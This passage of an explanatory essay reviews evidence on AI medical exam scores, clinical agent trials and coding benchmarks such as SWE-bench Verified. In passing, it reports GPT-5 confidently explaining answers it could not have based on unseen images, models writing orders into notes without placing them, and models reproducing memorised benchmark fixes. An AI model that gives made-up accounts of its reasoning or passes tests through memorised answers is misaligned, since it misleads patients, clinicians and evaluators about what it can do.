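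That sounds low, but some of the shortfall is inevitable. When every configuration gets 668 questions right, those 668 all tie for easiest, and the models' ranking can't reflect any differences between them. To find out how much this matters, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated a world where each question has a single difficulty for everybody and the models are simply stronger by a fixed amount. In the standard formula for this, the chance *p* of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

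ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = ability − difficulty

If the models' ability exceeds the candidates' by Δ, the models' odds of answering correctly are e^Δ times the candidates' odds on every question. For example, Δ = 3 multiplies the odds by about 20. On a question that half the candidates get right, the odds rise from 1:1 to 20:1, which gives the models a 95% chance of being right. On a question that only a fifth of candidates get right, the odds rise from 1:4 to 5:1, or an 83% chance. The models should therefore be wrong most often on the questions that people find hardest.

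The simulation used the value of Δ that reproduced the models' real average score. It predicted a correlation of 0.63, and none of its 2,000 runs produced a value as low as 0.40. It also predicted that about 51 questions would be answered correctly by every configuration but by fewer than half of the candidates, whereas the actual number was 147.

So the models differ from very good human candidates. Part of what makes a question hard for a person, perhaps that it depends on a rare fact most people have forgotten, doesn't make it hard for the models. But the simulation rules out only a uniform advantage on one scale. The 12 configurations are also versions of only four models, and related models tend to be right or wrong together. That alone would make them agree unanimously on more questions than 12 independent candidates would.

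The 0.40 also doesn't show that the models lack medical knowledge. On every question that at least 80% of candidates got right, at least half of the configurations were right too. We would expect this with scores so close to the maximum, so it isn't evidence that the models think like people. But it does mean that this exam contains nothing like the trivial task that Walsh expects to find.

The models' mistakes look fairly similar to people's. Across 672 wrong answers, the models picked the wrong option that human candidates chose most often 63.7% of the time. If the models had chosen among the wrong options in the same proportions as the candidates, the figure would have been 64.9%, a difference well within the margin of error.

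#### Tricks, pictures and explanations

The models may be exploiting patterns in how people write exam questions. To check, García-Hidalgo and colleagues trained a simple program to choose answers without medical knowledge, using only features such as an option's length, its position and words like "always". It got 34.4% right, against 25% for random guessing. Always choosing the longest option did just as well, at 34.6%.

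A trick that works a third of the time can't produce a score of 95%. The models did slightly better on questions that the program could solve (93.2%) than on the rest (91.7%), but people also found those questions easier, and after adjusting for this there was no clear sign that the cues had helped. Crude tricks are therefore an unlikely explanation for the scores, though the models may have used subtler ones that the program couldn't detect.

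The models were weaker on questions with images. In the medical exam, where they received the images, they got 89.9% of those questions right and 96.6% of the others. In the nursing and pharmacy exams, their score on image questions fell to 71.2%, which is still notable because they did not receive the images. The comparison is weak evidence of how well the models interpret images, since each group had only 24 image questions and the questions came from different exams.

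The study also tried to find out whether the models recall answers or reason their way to them. Claude Opus classified GPT-5.2's explanations for 238 correct answers, labelling 59% as factual recall and 35% as clinical reasoning. On the medical exam, however, it labelled 62% as clinical reasoning. This is weak evidence because no clinician checked the labels, and a written explanation may not match the process that produced the answer.

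### Whether memory explains the scores

The easiest objection to an exam result is that the model had already seen the answers. This contamination is a real problem for older question sets. García-Hidalgo and colleagues mention studies that found leakage of up to about 92%, and lower scores on rewritten questions.

However, the models' memory of particular questions is a poor explanation for the Spanish results. OpenAI and Anthropic released all the models in the study before candidates sat the exams, so the exact questions can hardly have been in the training data. García-Hidalgo and colleagues rightly add that the models may have met very similar questions from earlier years, but the researchers did not test for this.

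All ten models in the main comparison gave the same answer to question 77 of the Brazilian exam, but the preliminary answer key listed a different one. The examining institute later changed the key, and da Silva and colleagues treat the correction as confirming the models' answer. This is evidence that the models had not simply memorised the preliminary key, because they would then have given the old answer.

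Germany restricts access to its licensing questions, which makes leaks less likely. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* reports two checks that compared exam dates with the models' training cutoff dates, and neither showed signs of substantial direct contamination. Paraphrased questions from revision books could still have reached the training data, and nobody outside the companies can search that data for them.

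These results are good evidence against the claim that the models only recite. The models can answer questions they have not seen, in several languages and four health professions, so they have learned something general about medicine. But a new exam differs from earlier ones mostly in its wording. It covers the same diseases, usually with the same typical symptoms, in the same format, so a good score is still little evidence of intelligence on Chollet's definition.

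### What happens when researchers alter the questions

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a team at Microsoft, made a small change to the exam by removing the images from questions that pair a short case description with a medical image. The questions came from two sets named after the journals NEJM and JAMA. The team also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image, because the text contained little more than "What is the diagnosis?"

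| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA, with image | 86.6% | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| JAMA, without image | 82.9% | 74.9% | 82.7% |
| NEJM, with image | 80.9% | 80.0% | 80.9% |
| NEJM, without image | 67.6% | 65.0% | 67.0% |
| 175 that need the image, with it | 66.3% | 67.4% | 61.7% |
| 175 that need the image, without it | 37.7% | 37.1% | 37.7% |

The JAMA rows are mainly evidence about the questions, because if the text alone is enough to answer them, a good doctor could also do without the picture. *Differential Accuracy and Concordance of ChatGPT and DeepSeek for Image-Based Questions* reports a similar result for a medical school's exam questions. Removing the pictures did not significantly change either chatbot's score, but removing the text lowered both.

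The last row is more troubling. The models scored almost twice the 20% expected from random guessing on questions that should have been impossible. The older GPT-4o scored only 3.4% because it usually refused to answer. This was the lowest score, even though a sensible doctor would also refuse if the X-ray were missing.

GPT-5 beat chance without seeing the images, and Gu and colleagues looked for the reason in the answer options. When they shuffled the options, the model's score without images fell from 37.7% to 32.0%. When they replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, it fell to exactly 20%, which is chance. So the original wrong options had been helping the model. It may have recognised the set of options from its training data. Or it may have used the fact that question writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the right one is often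 the option with most in common with the others.

When the images were included, the same change had the opposite effect. GPT-5's score rose from 66.3% to 90.9% when the wrong options were irrelevant. A test-taker who can see something in the picture should improve in this way, because irrelevant options make a question easier. The result is evidence of real but imperfect visual skill, and it fits poorly with interpreting the study as showing that the models rely only on test-taking tricks.

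In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. That may be too harsh, because a model that ignored the image would have kept its old answer and scored close to zero. The new images may also have been harder to read, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge. Still, GPT-5 was right only about half the time with the new images, far less often than a radiologist should be.

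They also asked GPT-5 to explain answers it had given without an image. It sometimes confidently gave an explanation that it could not have based on anything it saw, and a student who did this in an oral exam would fail regardless of their written mark.

Other researchers have altered text-only questions. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* uses an automated attacker to rewrite cases, for example by adding distracting stories, misleading hints or physiologically impossible details. It found that every model it tested lacked robustness, including on MedQA, a widely used set of licensing-style questions. But an attacker that searches for a model's weak points will usually find some, so these results are closer to worst-case than average performance. People also give worse answers when someone tries to mislead them. Some altered questions also describe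 cases that could not occur in a clinic. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* found that only 58% of the robustness studies it reviewed reported involving experts.

Newer models do better on both damaged and intact questions. Gu and colleagues consider this a real but modest gain in ability, and found that the newest models could be as brittle as older ones. The newest model they tested was GPT-5, which is a year older than GPT-6 Astra. Brittleness may well have decreased since then, but a higher score on intact questions would not show it, because brittle models already scored well on those.

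### An admission test with no medicine in it

The Test for Medical Studies (TMS), which many German medical schools use to choose their students, differs more from the licensing exam. It requires no medical knowledge. The questions contain all the information applicants need, and applicants have to reason from it, for example by working out from which side a picture shows a tangle of tubes inside a cube. Psychologists call this ability fluid intelligence, as opposed to crystallized intelligence, which is the use of accumulated knowledge. In people, aptitude tests of this kind predict success in medical studies fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.5.

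In *Performance of Large Language Models on Cognitive Aptitude Testing*, Stelling, Kraus and colleagues (2026) gave eight models questions from old TMS papers in October 2025, and repeated each test five times. The seven models that could process images averaged 64.4% on the full set of 144 questions, compared with 20% for guessing. The average was 72.5% on the text questions, which all eight models took, and 55.8% on the visual ones. By comparison, GPT-4, which is older than any of these models, scored about 85% on Germany's medical licensing exam.

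Claude Sonnet 4.5, which appears in several of these studies, scored 97.0% on the Spanish medical exam under the neutral prompt and 91.3% on the Brazilian one. But it scored 67.4% on the German admission test, the second-best result of the seven. This would be odd in a person, because students normally have to get into medical school before they can learn enough to pass the final exam.

There are several reasons not to read too much into this result. A raw score of 64% doesn't show where the models would rank among applicants. An aptitude test has to be hard enough to spread applicants out, and the average candidate in Spain got about 65% on the medical exam. Stelling and colleagues also used the ordinary web versions of the models with default settings and told them to reply with a single letter, which is a bad way to get the best out of a reasoning model. Much of the shortfall came from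 the visual questions, so it partly reflects difficulty with images. On text questions alone, the gap to the licensing exams is much smaller.

Contamination can't be the reason for the low scores. The questions came from published papers, and any that the models had memorised would have raised the scores.

The models' answers also changed from one run to the next. Stelling and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two runs always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. The averages ranged from 0.21 to 0.68, with most models in the lower part of that range. Someone who has worked out an answer will usually give it again, so low agreement suggests the models were guessing on many questions. On the Brazilian knowledge exam, by contrast, their scores barely changed between runs, although those tests used settings that reduce random variation.

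This was the situation in late 2025. Astra's near-perfect score on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3 a year later suggests that a current model with a good harness would also do much better on the TMS. That would remove the contrast between exam and aptitude scores for the newest models, but it would not justify inferring general reasoning from an exam score. In October 2025, an excellent mark on a licensing exam was a poor guide to how the same model would do on an aptitude test, and people who relied on the exam to judge general reasoning would have been wrong. Evidence that Astra reasons well about unfamiliar problems comes from tests that contain them, such as ARC-AGI-3.

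### From the exam to the clinic

The later links in Kane's chain concern work with patients, and exams provide little evidence for them. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies AI evaluation, argued with colleagues in the journal NEJM AI that medical exam benchmarks distract the field from the tasks that matter. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, she says that much of the optimism about medical AI rests on exam results, and that hospitals and companies are now acting on that optimism with real patients. The article cites a review that found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used data from real patients, and very few tested whether a model could write a prescription or summarise a conversation.

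Raji says exams are popular because they are "the most available medical tests out there." A researcher can download one and have a result the same day. She also says that multiple-choice questions don't indicate how real doctors perform, which is a stronger claim than her argument needs. A doctor who doesn't know which drugs interact is dangerous, and a written exam can detect this. Her argument needs only that the exam covers a small part of the job and that nobody can assume a model can do the rest. Messick calls such partial coverage construct underrepresentation. A higher score doesn't fix it, because even a model that scores 100% has only answered the questions on the exam.

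An exam score is an even weaker basis for deciding to use a model in patient care. *Position: Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI* points out that many health AI systems with strong results on past data later failed in practice, while others with modest benchmark scores have clearly benefited patients. It recommends using benchmarks to choose which models deserve a proper trial, but never to justify deploying one.

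## From exam questions to patient care

Doctors rarely choose from a list of answers. They have to question and examine patients to find out what is wrong, decide which tests are worth doing, prescribe treatment, and change the plan if it doesn't work. Researchers have tested language models on a fair amount of this work, and the models have done better than Raji's criticism of exams might suggest. But most of these models were a year or two old when the results came out, and they outperformed doctors almost entirely in settings without a real patient present.

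### Written cases and emergency records

In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave several sets of written cases to o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024, and compared it with hundreds of physicians. One set was 143 diagnostic puzzles from the New England Journal of Medicine. The model had to write its own list of possible diagnoses, so it couldn't get help from answer options, as GPT-5 did on some exam questions. The right diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and first in 52%. The model did almost as well on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%) as on earlier ones (79.8%), so memorization probably explains little of the result.

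Another set tested how well a doctor explains the reasoning behind a diagnosis. o1-preview got full marks on 78 of 80 write-ups, while senior physicians did so on 28 of 80. But the model did not list significantly more of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses (those that are dangerous to overlook) than the physicians did.

The largest gap came from five cases about what to do next for a patient. The model's median score was 89%. Physicians with their usual resources had scored 34% in an earlier study, and those who could consult GPT-4 had scored 41%. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, allenlimd objects that this gap can't be cleanly attributed to the model being better than physicians. Awarding points item by item rewards listing more items, and a language model can write a long answer without getting tired or bored. Five cases is also a very small sample.

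Doctors must also revise a diagnosis when new information arrives. Medical schools examine this skill with script concordance tests, which ask how far a new finding makes a diagnosis more or less likely. Brodeur and colleagues used a more numerical task, in which the right revision follows from Bayes' rule:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a test result is in people with the disease as in people without it. If a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, or odds of 1:9, a result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises the odds to 1:1, or a 50% chance. On five problems of this kind, o1-preview did only slightly better than GPT-4 overall, though it did clearly better than both GPT-4 and the clinicians on one about reduced blood flow to the heart. The 553 clinicians' estimates varied much more than the models' did, as one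 would expect when comparing hundreds of people with one program.

In the strongest part of the study, the researchers tested o1, the full version of the model, on the records of 76 randomly selected patients from a Boston emergency department. The model and two senior physicians each suggested diagnoses at three stages of each patient's stay, and two other physicians graded the suggestions without knowing who had made them. The table gives the share of patients for whom each found the exact diagnosis or a very close one.

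| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The study had only 76 patients, and the model's lead over the better physician was nine patients at triage and two at admission. Two physicians are also a small sample of the profession. Still, the patient records were ordinary and unedited, so they are better evidence than the written cases.

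The main limit is that both sides worked only from text. This probably handicapped the physicians more, since they normally see how ill a patient looks. A nurse or doctor had also already met the patient and written down what seemed important. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency staff often have to decide who needs treatment first and who can go home, and that these decisions often don't depend on a correct diagnosis.

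### Collecting the information

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIRA, an agent that has to gather the facts itself. It works in a simulated hospital record system, where it questions a patient, orders blood tests and scans, reads the results, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and books operations. The cases come from the records of real emergency patients with one of eight conditions, such as appendicitis or pneumonia. A second language model plays the patient and answers from the history in the record.

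MIRA's diagnosis matched the one in the hospital's records in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians using the same system agreed with the records 78.1% of the time, and a group of mostly junior doctors did so 71.1% of the time.

These physicians probably do better at work than they did in the simulation, where the board-certified group ordered only 28.3% of the blood tests and 38.3% of the procedures that the patients' real doctors had ordered. MIRA ordered 51.1% of the tests and 53.5% of the procedures. The physicians may have ordered less because the software was unfamiliar, or because nobody would suffer from a mistake. The 78.1% measures how doctors did in a simulation, while the reference answers came from doctors who had treated the actual patients.

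In a separate test with 80 constructed cases, MIRA never sent home a patient who needed a hospital bed. It was overcautious about blood clots in the lung, and admitted 6 of the 20 patients who could have gone home. When Ferber and colleagues changed the patient's sex, diagnostic accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. They consider MIRA robust because this drop was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for having tested six such changes. That seems generous, since a test with 80 cases could easily miss a real effect of this size.

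The largest limitation is that the patient was simulated and gave consistent answers to rephrased questions 99.4% of the time, while real patients forget things and contradict themselves. The records also come from a widely used research database. Researchers have to register for access, but Ferber and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the records were in the model's training data.

Google's AMIE has been tested in conversations with actors playing patients. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with 21 primary care physicians in 100 scenarios. Each scenario had three visits, so AMIE and the physicians had to respond to test results and to treatments that had or hadn't worked. The actors communicated with both by text chat, and specialists judged the resulting plans without knowing who had written them.

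The specialists rated the overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits for AMIE and 72% for the physicians. By the third visit, the figures were 98% and 81%. The gap was widest on precision, for example whether the plan named a drug and dose rather than just "an antibiotic". AMIE's treatment recommendations were precise enough in 96% of first visits, compared with 62% for the physicians. AMIE did much less well on a separate multiple-choice test about medicines. Even when it could look things up, it got only 57.9% of the harder questions right, though the physicians got 47.8%.

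Several of the ratings depended on British clinical guidelines. AMIE was built to search and cite these guidelines, while the physicians worked in Canada and India and may not have known them well. The physicians could consult the guidelines during the study, but AMIE still had some advantage. In the physicians' favour, the visits took place a day or two apart instead of weeks or months, which made it easier to remember the patient.

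The main limitation is again that the consultations took place by text chat, so neither the physicians nor AMIE could hear a cough or see a rash. A follow-up study, *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), moves both to video calls, using 100 scenarios that include visual cues and guided physical examinations.

In simulation, models can already work with more than text. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, had one manage virtual patients in four emergencies, interpreting text, sound and scans in real time. The model stabilised the patients, and the researchers call it a competent virtual physician. Four scenarios are too few to show how it would handle the variety of a real emergency department. Alfonso Valencia, a computational biologist in Barcelona, makes a similar point about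 MIRA and AMIE in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). He calls both significant technical advances, but says they are research developments rather than systems that real hospitals use.

### Getting the whole case right

Exams award marks question by question, but a patient needs the diagnosis, the drug and the follow-up all to be right. Suppose a case has five steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. If mistakes are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely, the chance of getting all five right is:

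0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

A model with an excellent score per step would therefore make at least one mistake in 41% of cases. To get 90% of whole cases right, it would need about 97.9% accuracy at each step.

The independence assumption matters a great deal. The model would get 90% of cases completely right if all its mistakes fell in the same tenth of the cases, but only 50% if every faulty case contained exactly one mistake. In practice mistakes probably cluster somewhat, because some patients are puzzling at every step and a wrong diagnosis tends to lead to a wrong treatment.

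Cha, Zhao and Zong (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance on Multistep Clinical Cases*, tested models on 189 cases from the Chinese medical licensing exam, each with two to four questions. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, answered 89.9% of the questions correctly but got every question right in only 79.9% of the cases. If its errors were independent of each other, the expected figure would be 76.6%. GPT-4o answered 83.5% of the questions correctly and got every question right in 65.6% of the cases, compared with an expected 64.4%.

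The drop is therefore about what we would expect from multiplying the chances of answering each question correctly, so it is not evidence that the models have a special difficulty in connecting one step to the next. The study could not have detected such a difficulty, because the models answered each question in a separate conversation and so could not carry an early mistake into later answers or notice it. Doctors would also score lower on whole cases than on single questions.

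The steps in *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) do depend on one another. Its 100 tasks come from real consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. An agent has to search a patient's records, work out what to do, place the orders and write the notes, which takes 27 actions on average. There are between six and seven checkpoints per task, and the agent must pass all of them to complete the task.

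The best of 12 models, GPT-5.5, completed 46.3% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with 31.7%. These scores are much lower than the exam scores, partly because a task counts as completed only if the model passes every checkpoint. If checkpoints were independent and equally hard, a model that passed each one 89% of the time would complete about 46% of the tasks.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on 28% of the tasks and failed in all three on about 43%. If every task had the same 46.3% chance of success on each attempt, these figures would be about 10% (0.463³) and 15%. So the model can do some of these tasks fairly dependably and others hardly at all, while its results on the rest vary from one attempt to the next. That is better than being unreliable on every task, provided that someone can tell in advance which tasks it does dependably.

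When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 made mistakes, they seldom reached a wrong conclusion. More often they got the general idea right but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. They also sometimes wrote the correct order in their notes but never placed it, so a real patient would have gone without the treatment. A written exam would not catch this kind of mistake, because the answer on paper is correct.

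Liu and colleagues compared models only with one another, so the 46.3% figure doesn't show that a model is worse than a doctor. They also gave every model the same simple harness, and a better one might have included a reminder to place orders. GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, and this kind of gap may have narrowed a good deal since.

### Harm from what a model leaves out

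In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Haredasht and colleagues (2025) graded mistakes by how badly they could hurt a patient. They took 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. For each one, three physicians rated the possible actions for benefit and harm. A mistake counts as severe only if all three agree. The latest version of the study includes tests from May and June 2026 and focuses on 20 language models and four clinical tools.

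If a doctor had followed the advice exactly, it could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. More than 80% of the severe mistakes were omissions, such as leaving out a critical test. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model's advice was better than none. A patient who can see a specialist tomorrow has a better alternative than doing nothing, but many patients wait months.

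Some of this potential harm may reflect how the answers were scored. A grading program marks an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model might reasonably have left to the doctor. General models also improved when the prompt encouraged complete advice. But strict grading alone would not explain why adding details that shouldn't have changed the advice lowered every model's score, as similar changes did on exam questions.

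### Patients and doctors as users

Most people who ask a chatbot about their health do not write a tidy case report. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested chatbots with ordinary users. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what the person should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

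When the researchers gave the full description directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average but chose the right course of action in only 56.3% of cases. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group named a relevant condition significantly more often than the people who used the models, and chose the right action about as often.

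Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition only about two thirds of the time, because users often hadn't given them all the relevant details. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out something important. Users then left about half of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models also made wrong suggestions, and users were not very good at telling them from the right ones. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

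One of the main things doctors learn is how to get the story out of someone who doesn't know which details matter, so it would be unfair to blame the users for this. Exam questions don't test that skill because they supply the details. Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on exam questions about the same topics were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. The models did better when simulated users replaced the human ones, but their performance with simulated users was only weakly related to their performance with people, which is a reason to be careful with MIRA's results.

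The models in this study date from 2024, and the participants were healthy people imagining an illness. A newer model may ask better questions. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* describes a dispute about this involving ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's medical version of its chatbot. A paper in Nature Health found that it underestimated the severity of 52% of emergencies. A member of OpenAI's health team replied that the test had forced the model to choose an answer after one message, and that about 85% of the worrying results came from a single scenario. When OpenAI let the model respond freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of those cases. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this answer, but a group at Macquarie University made a similar criticism. Even a model that asks for more information could still give wrong advice after the patient replies.

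Doctors have trouble using the models too. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote plans for the NOHARM cases, some with access to GPT-5.4. The physicians with access did better than those without it, but worse than leading models did alone. Those who used the model exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and often left out good advice it had given. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did and higher than the model, so they evidently knew things the model had missed.

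Research with actual patients has begun, though there is much less of it. Kucharski reports on an analysis of a language model that advised clinicians in Kenyan primary care clinics during almost 1,500 visits. Its recommendations agreed with local guidelines 99% of the time, and it corrected potentially risky decisions in about 8% of visits. But the clinicians ignored just over 60% of its suggestions for editing their records, and when they did act on its suggestions, they were more likely to adopt harmful ones than beneficial ones. Since the model made so few bad suggestions, the clinicians must have been poor at recognising the good ones. Agreement with guidelines also doesn't show whether the patients got better.

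*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) also tested AMIE in a working primary care clinic. A feasibility study tests whether a clinic can use a system safely. Showing that patients recover sooner or live longer would take a larger trial that randomly assigns them to care with or without the model.

### General models against medical products

The case for generality is strongest when a model that wasn't built for medicine beats products made for doctors. In a comparison published in Nature Medicine in June 2026, general models such as Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert, two tools that doctors use to look up answers to clinical questions. The same models also write software and translate novels. Their medical skill may be a by-product of broad training, which is what we would expect if premise 3 were at least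 partly true.

Liévin and colleagues provide some independent support for this reading. They built AMIE on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model that needed medical training and an elaborate harness to perform well. When they put the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash into the same harness, it did little or no better in automated tests than it did without the harness. GPT-5 and other general models also did about as well as AMIE on the questions about medicines. Within about a year, improvements in general models had made much of the specialised engineering unnecessary.

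Kucharski describes objections to the Nature Medicine comparison. OpenEvidence complained that the general models had already seen some of the benchmark questions and answers. It also gave an example of its tool losing 20% on HealthBench, a test that OpenAI created, for not using a particular email header. OpenEvidence is not neutral, and had itself advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam. But the paper's peer reviewers also worried that it was circular to use benchmarks that share methods and institutions with the models they rank, and the researchers added a third test in response.

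NOHARM gives the opposite ranking. On its cases, the four clinical tools made fewer severe mistakes than the general models and had better overall scores. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the clinical tools are themselves language models connected to a library of medical articles and guidelines. Better performance by the tools would show that a good library helps them, as it helps human doctors, and would not be evidence against the breadth of the underlying model.

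The broad reading is harder to reconcile with Gemini 3.1's result in *PhysicianBench*. Gemini, one of the winners in Nature Medicine, completed only 6% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 completed almost eight times as many. Gemini's poor fit with the simple harness may explain some of its low score, but a doctor with the same medical knowledge would not have so much trouble ordering a test. At least one frontier model therefore has medical knowledge without a matching ability to carry out medical work.

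Sceptics can also point out how much of medicine these comparisons leave out. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians had cleaned up many of their cases, which may make the models look better, and that their study did not cover decisions about surgery. Nobody in these studies had to feel an abdomen or calm a frightened child. Neither the DeepMind levels nor the ten abilities would require a model to do the physical work, but both would require it to get the story from a confused person and to remember to place the order it has just written down.

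## What passing a coding test shows

Grading a treatment plan takes several physicians, and they often disagree. A program is much easier to grade, because a computer can run it and compare the output with the right answer. Mark Chen, Greg Brockman and colleagues at OpenAI built HumanEval on this idea in 2021, and later coding benchmarks followed its pattern. Each problem describes a short function in words, the model writes the function, and a grading program checks its output on a few inputs. Programmers call these checks unit tests, and a function counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

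Passing unit tests shows only that a function works on the inputs tested. Suppose a problem asks for the second-largest number in a list, and every list in the tests has three numbers. A function that returns the median will pass, because the median of three numbers is the second-largest. But for a list of five numbers, it returns the third-largest.

### From programs to a percentage

A model picks its words partly at random, so ten requests for the same function can produce ten different programs, some right and some wrong. The usual score, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of *k* programs passes the tests. To estimate it, researchers generate *n* programs, count the *c* that pass, and calculate:

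pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs out of *n*, and C(n−c, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* programs that are all wrong. If 3 of 10 programs are right, pass@1 is 1 − 7/10, or 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and in 21 of those all five are wrong, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

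The same model can therefore score 30% or 92%, and which figure matters depends on the user. Pass@1 is the relevant figure for someone who uses the first program the model generates. Pass@5 is relevant for someone who can generate five programs and reliably pick out one that works, for example by running a thorough set of tests. Without a way to identify a working program, generating five gives the user no advantage over generating one. Even pass@1 overstates the model's reliability for a job that has to go right every time, since the chance that two programs drawn from the ten are both right is only 3/45, or about 7%.

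Comparing scores for different *k* also shows whether a model fails at random or keeps failing the same problems. On SRE-Bench, where models work out what a program does without seeing its source code, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If Sol had the same chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 96% within four attempts, so there must be many tasks that it almost never solves. Astra's score rose from 88.0% to 99.2%, so there are very few tasks that it almost never solves.

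HumanEval no longer separates the best models. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) puts top scores on HumanEval and a similar test at 85% to 95%.

### A bug report as an exam question

SWE-bench, released in 2023, replaced short functions with real repairs to real software. It works like this:

1. Researchers take a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects, choosing one that the project's developers have already fixed.
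2. They restore the project's code to its state before the fix.
3. The model receives the report and the code, and writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code.
4. A grading program applies the patch and runs two sets of tests that the model has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The second set passed before the fix and should still pass, which checks that the patch broke nothing else.
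5. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

This is much closer to a programmer's job than HumanEval is. But the developers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, and a different fix may be just as good. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests load a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers added but the bug report doesn't mention. A model that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails the tests.

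In another example, from the mathematics library SymPy, the developers fixed three faults at once. Models were told about only one of them, but the tests check all three, so models often repaired that fault and still failed.

A wrong patch can pass when the tests check too little. According to the SymPy report, the program misses the solution 0 for one equation. If the only test for this fault used that equation, a patch that added 0 to the solutions in that single case would pass, but the program would still be wrong for every similar equation.

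### How two benchmarks wore out

OpenAI tried to remove such problems in 2024. Three experienced engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Developers of frontier models soon reported their scores on it routinely. By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the limits of the models or flaws in the tasks.

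OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its reasoning model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that a correct patch didn't need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out. These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI had picked tasks that o3 had trouble with. But the 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score about 84%, so the best models were already close to the limit.

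The models may have succeeded partly through memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. A human Django expert might remember this too, and it would be useful at work, but on the test it gives away part of the answer.

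OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the task descriptions word for word. Gemini produced the correct change to the code from a task's identification number alone, which programming skill can't explain. It is unknown how many points memorization added to the models' scores, since a model that remembers a fix might also have been able to work it out. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro.

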